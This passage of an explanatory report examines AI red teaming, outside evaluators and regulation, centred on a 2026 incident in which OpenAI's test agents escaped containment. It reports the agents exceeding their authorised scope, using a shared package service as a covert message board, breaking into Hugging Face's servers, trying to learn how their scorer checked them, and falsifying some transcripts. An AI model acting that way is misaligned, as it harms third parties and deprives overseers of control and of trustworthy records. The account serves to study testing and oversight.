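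They hope that prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, which still exists but does much less damage than it did in the early 2000s. The comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because Multics avoided most buffer overflows through the design of its language and hardware, and nobody has yet found a reliable equivalent for a model that processes instructions and data as the same text.

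### No kernel for a model

Anderson's panel wanted a security kernel small enough to check completely. A language model has billions of parameters and no short list of operations to prove correct. Even a developer with a perfect method of proof would first have to define a harmful answer as precisely as Bell and LaPadula defined a forbidden read.

It may be more practical to treat the model as untrusted and put the kernel around it. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. Dziemian and colleagues want designers to limit what agents can do and to keep untrusted text from deciding which actions the agents take.

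In Baker's case, an ordinary program could check every action her agent requested. Adams's message might cause the agent to try to send him her assessment, but the program would block the request because the file was Top Secret. The checking program would serve as the reference monitor, and the language model would take the place of the untrusted user program.

Such a program could not stop every attack in the Gray Swan contest. The organisers chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work. An agent that sorts mail needs permission to mark messages as read, so an access check would let it hide the contract deadline by marking that message as read. The program would also not block a harmful answer to a user who had asked for it.

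### Is it security theatre?

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues criticised attack tests of AI models as security theatre, meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer. They had examined six exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON, a hacker conference. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Examples of the findings were public in only three cases. Hired members of the public and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and they tended to return to subjects where bad answers were easy to get.

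Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could become a stamp of approval. They relied only on public documents, so they may have missed changes that companies made privately. They objected specifically to presenting red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI, and acknowledged that all six exercises had uncovered harms that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

Companies have reasons to like red-teaming whether or not it works. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that it reassures the public, governments and investors, and reports a suspicion that some of it distracts attention from reckless releases. The manufacturers who advertised that a tiger team had found nothing were also using a test to reassure people.

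Other critics consider the name an overstatement. According to CSET, some experts say that trying out prompts is closer to stress testing than to cybersecurity red teaming, which imitates a particular kind of enemy. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, is more favourable. Its *AI Red Teaming* treats the practice as one part of the testing and evaluation that software engineers have used for more than forty years. But it defines AI red teaming as third-party evaluation, which would exclude Microsoft's own team.

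Sinha and colleagues defend AI red teaming by proposing to make it more like cyber red teaming. Feffer, Sinha and Hoda Heidari worked on both this paper and the 2024 critique. The newer paper compares 99 publications on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. None of the AI publications described the preparatory stage in which cyber testers and their hosts agree on the work. Attacks on AI components were missing from the cyber publications.

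They want AI testers to begin with written rules of engagement that set out the test's scope, the enemy to imitate, and how the testers will report their findings. They also criticise jailbreak research that ignores easier ways to get the same result. Getting information out of a model proves little about the danger if an attacker could find it with a web search.

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI is so unlike ordinary software that cybersecurity methods would hold testers back. People who take this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which kind of flaw they use. The example of Microsoft's video product supports their argument, but it applies better to hijacked agents than to stereotyped pictures, where there may be no attacker to imitate. For such harms, the report summarised in Digital Government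 Hub's *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* recommends involving the public more widely.

The Gray Swan contests address part of the 2024 criticism. The organisers stated what counted as success, published their counts, and after the later contest gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models. The complaint about consequences still applies, because no result in either contest would have kept a model off the market. The break-in to DIAOLS, by contrast, ended that system's chance of certification. An AI developer could give its own tests similar consequences by stating beforehand which findings would stop a release.

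## Who tests AI agents, and how the tests are contained

The Air Force trusted Karger and Schell when they attacked Multics, a machine whose security it distrusted. In a test of an AI agent's hacking skill, the agent is both the attacker and the system under test, so the staff have to keep it from attacking anything else. Containment was a problem even with trusted testers, as the two officers' disarmed trap door spread to other customers' computers. In July 2026, containment failed at OpenAI when its agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

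### A hacking test with the safeguards off

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gave an agent a target program with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness, and no other, to retrieve a piece of data called a flag.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that it had tested two models without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use with safeguards. The other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to persist at long tasks and work with other agents.

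The instructions authorised each agent to attack only its own target. Each agent ran in a container, a closed-off working area on a computer, without direct access to the internet. But agents sometimes needed standard software packages, so OpenAI supplied these through Artifactory, a commercial product it ran on its own network. Many agents shared this Artifactory service.

The agents used the shared service as a message board, which made it a kind of covert channel. Flaws in the same service let them reach the internet.

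The test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out, because an agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. It included 198 tasks, 22 per cent of the total, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. If the estimate is right, models must have got some of their correct answers in ways the test did not allow.

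### Two months of warnings

During training, OpenAI's agents had begun leaving each other notes on the package service by 12 May. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw both the notes and the access around then.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service on 4 July.

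OpenAI then took the service offline, repaired the flaw it had found, told the manufacturer and started a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service had started, and soon found a different flaw in the service that gave them a regular way out. The second tiger team in Anderson's report had similarly found another flaw after 250 repairs to its target.

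Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI puts it more mildly, conceding that some early signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders who handled incidents did not grasp the message board's importance at the time.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff used their discretion to let the test continue. The Ware task force's Policy Panel had given the security officer the same kind of discretion.

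### Seven hundred agents

OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in the new runs. Wijk and his co-authors, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face from outside OpenAI, found that about 1,200 of these agents used the main message board. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

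The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents used login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private collections of source code.

OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the board. In their recorded reasoning, however, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had apparently never built such a check. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly a search for information about the scorer. Their account fits the evidence better because it explains why the agents kept going after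 they could already produce the answers.

The agents' reasoning also shows that many recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. A human tester who leaves the agreed scope may be fired or prosecuted. OpenAI wrote its rules of engagement into the agents' instructions, and the barriers meant to back up those rules failed.

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion itself. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

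OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's internal systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these because it knew an attacker had taken them, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

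A week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected it to its own test because the agents had gone on to attack OpenAI as well. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face might have waited much longer for an answer.

Containment failed in other tests too. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured hacking evaluations. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular, a company that tests AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

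### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July. It removed Artifactory from the test environment and cut the network connections available to agents. High-risk tests now have to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent out.

The company also extended its automatic monitoring of models' recorded reasoning and actions. A serious alert now pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that the new monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

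The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor, because OpenAI's tools raised an alert in June and its staff correctly identified the cause, but nobody stopped the run. Such a monitor also depends on accurate records. The outside investigators found small falsifications, all apparently experiments, in roughly 7 per cent of the agents' transcripts. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both statements can be true if the monitors use different logs from those the investigators saw, but an agent that could falsify one record might learn to falsify another.

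OpenAI also reports that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when it repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That is reassuring for customers, but testing remains a problem because a company has to run a model without safeguards to find out what it can do without them.

### Six days on OpenAI's premises

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

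The longer stay gave them much better evidence. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196, picked by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They expanded and revised their report after each return visit.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and agreed seven questions with them. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how the behaviour arose in training, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms of the agreement. The investigators stated that, except where they said so, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some of their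 wording.

They could not read all the material, because there were more than a thousand transcripts and most were extremely long. They gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their figures for agents and messages are fairly reliable, because they could trace sample messages to the transcripts. Their account of the agents' motives relies more on the model's summaries.

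METR wants fuller investigations after such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Who gets to test

The people who test AI models differ in what they can see and say. None of the outsiders in this table has an announced power to stop a release:

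| Tester | Access | Publication | Influence over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | The fullest | The company decides | Advises the company's leaders |
| Outside testers on single projects | Usually versions of a model from shortly before release | Often through the developer's own report | Reports its findings |
| US and UK government institutes | Models made available by voluntary agreement | Can publish results | Reports its findings |
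| METR at Anthropic | Roughly that of a staff risk assessor | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Reports its findings |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Agreed separately for each project | Allowed, with restrictions that vary | Reports its findings |

Most testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Even internal testers may only advise. At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and a committee of the board of its parent foundation oversees safety.

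Outside testers have usually arrived late. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among the testers of its o3 model. It had given outside assessors early versions and final release candidates. OpenAI said it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left the company to judge what was relevant.

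The two government institutes published their first joint test in 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they got Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. The American institute tested under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could make the weakness public but not order a fix.

### METR moves into Anthropic

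In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic started first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work there and would publish its assessments.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team has six people, who have company computers and desks. They can't see customers' data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can insist on removing certain narrow kinds of information. METR can then say publicly that it disagrees, without revealing the removed information.

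Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR at the highest. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. The same report says that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The company admits that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic chose METR itself, while regulators choose a bank's examiners.

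### Four narrower projects at OpenAI

OpenAI set out its own principles in September, including time for it to fix problems before evaluators published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is studying misbehaviour in one large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training.

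OpenAI gives the four firms considerable access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's list, which includes source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with researchers, depending on what each project needs. But critics soon pointed out that employees had more access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to interview staff. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

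OpenAI also limits what Apollo and Transluce can publish. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would have covered the research model in the July attack.

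Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that OpenAI can approve members of the research teams in many cases and has too much say over what they investigate. The magazine is not neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI concedes that METR's project is narrower than METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also say the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They had worked closely with METR on the July investigation, and OpenAI had reportedly accused them of sharing information improperly.

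OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Thezvi welcomes the four projects but thinks they fall well short of the September promise. He also points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The July attack suggests such a check would be useful, since OpenAI's staff had seen the warnings and decided to carry on.

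### Outsiders or insiders?

Outside testers don't have a product to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it does this kind of work, but the facts support it. The main model in the attack was never going to be released, so a test just before release would not have covered it.

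Insiders know the systems better than outside testers do. Wijk and his co-authors had to ask OpenAI's researchers how their data had been selected and could not run the research model themselves. Insiders can also act faster. Kumari notes that they can find a weakness during training and correct it before release. Only someone on duty can stop a test within half an hour of an alert.

Secrecy is the harder problem. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so it wants evaluators to read the evidence in private and publish their conclusions. An evaluator may also work for rival companies, so Anthropic keeps the METR team's work from METR staff on other projects. But details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of why the model misbehaved. If the company controls redactions, it can protect both its business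 and its reputation by removing those details.

In July, OpenAI's own staff knew about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face began, but that knowledge alone did not prevent it. An outsider with the same access might have judged the danger differently, but could have stopped the run only by persuading OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators' findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

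### Promises and legal powers

Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 and committed to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its four projects. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose a lenient auditor or ended an assessment early would break its promise without breaking the law. The accord also doesn't create a standing body like the technical agent that the Ware task force wanted.

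Courts may get involved after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state still has to prove that accusation, but the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over documents that it would not have shown to an invited evaluator.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which no embedded evaluator can do. But the Act generally doesn't cover research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The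 Commission could therefore act more easily against a dangerous product than against a dangerous test of a model that never became a product, like the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.
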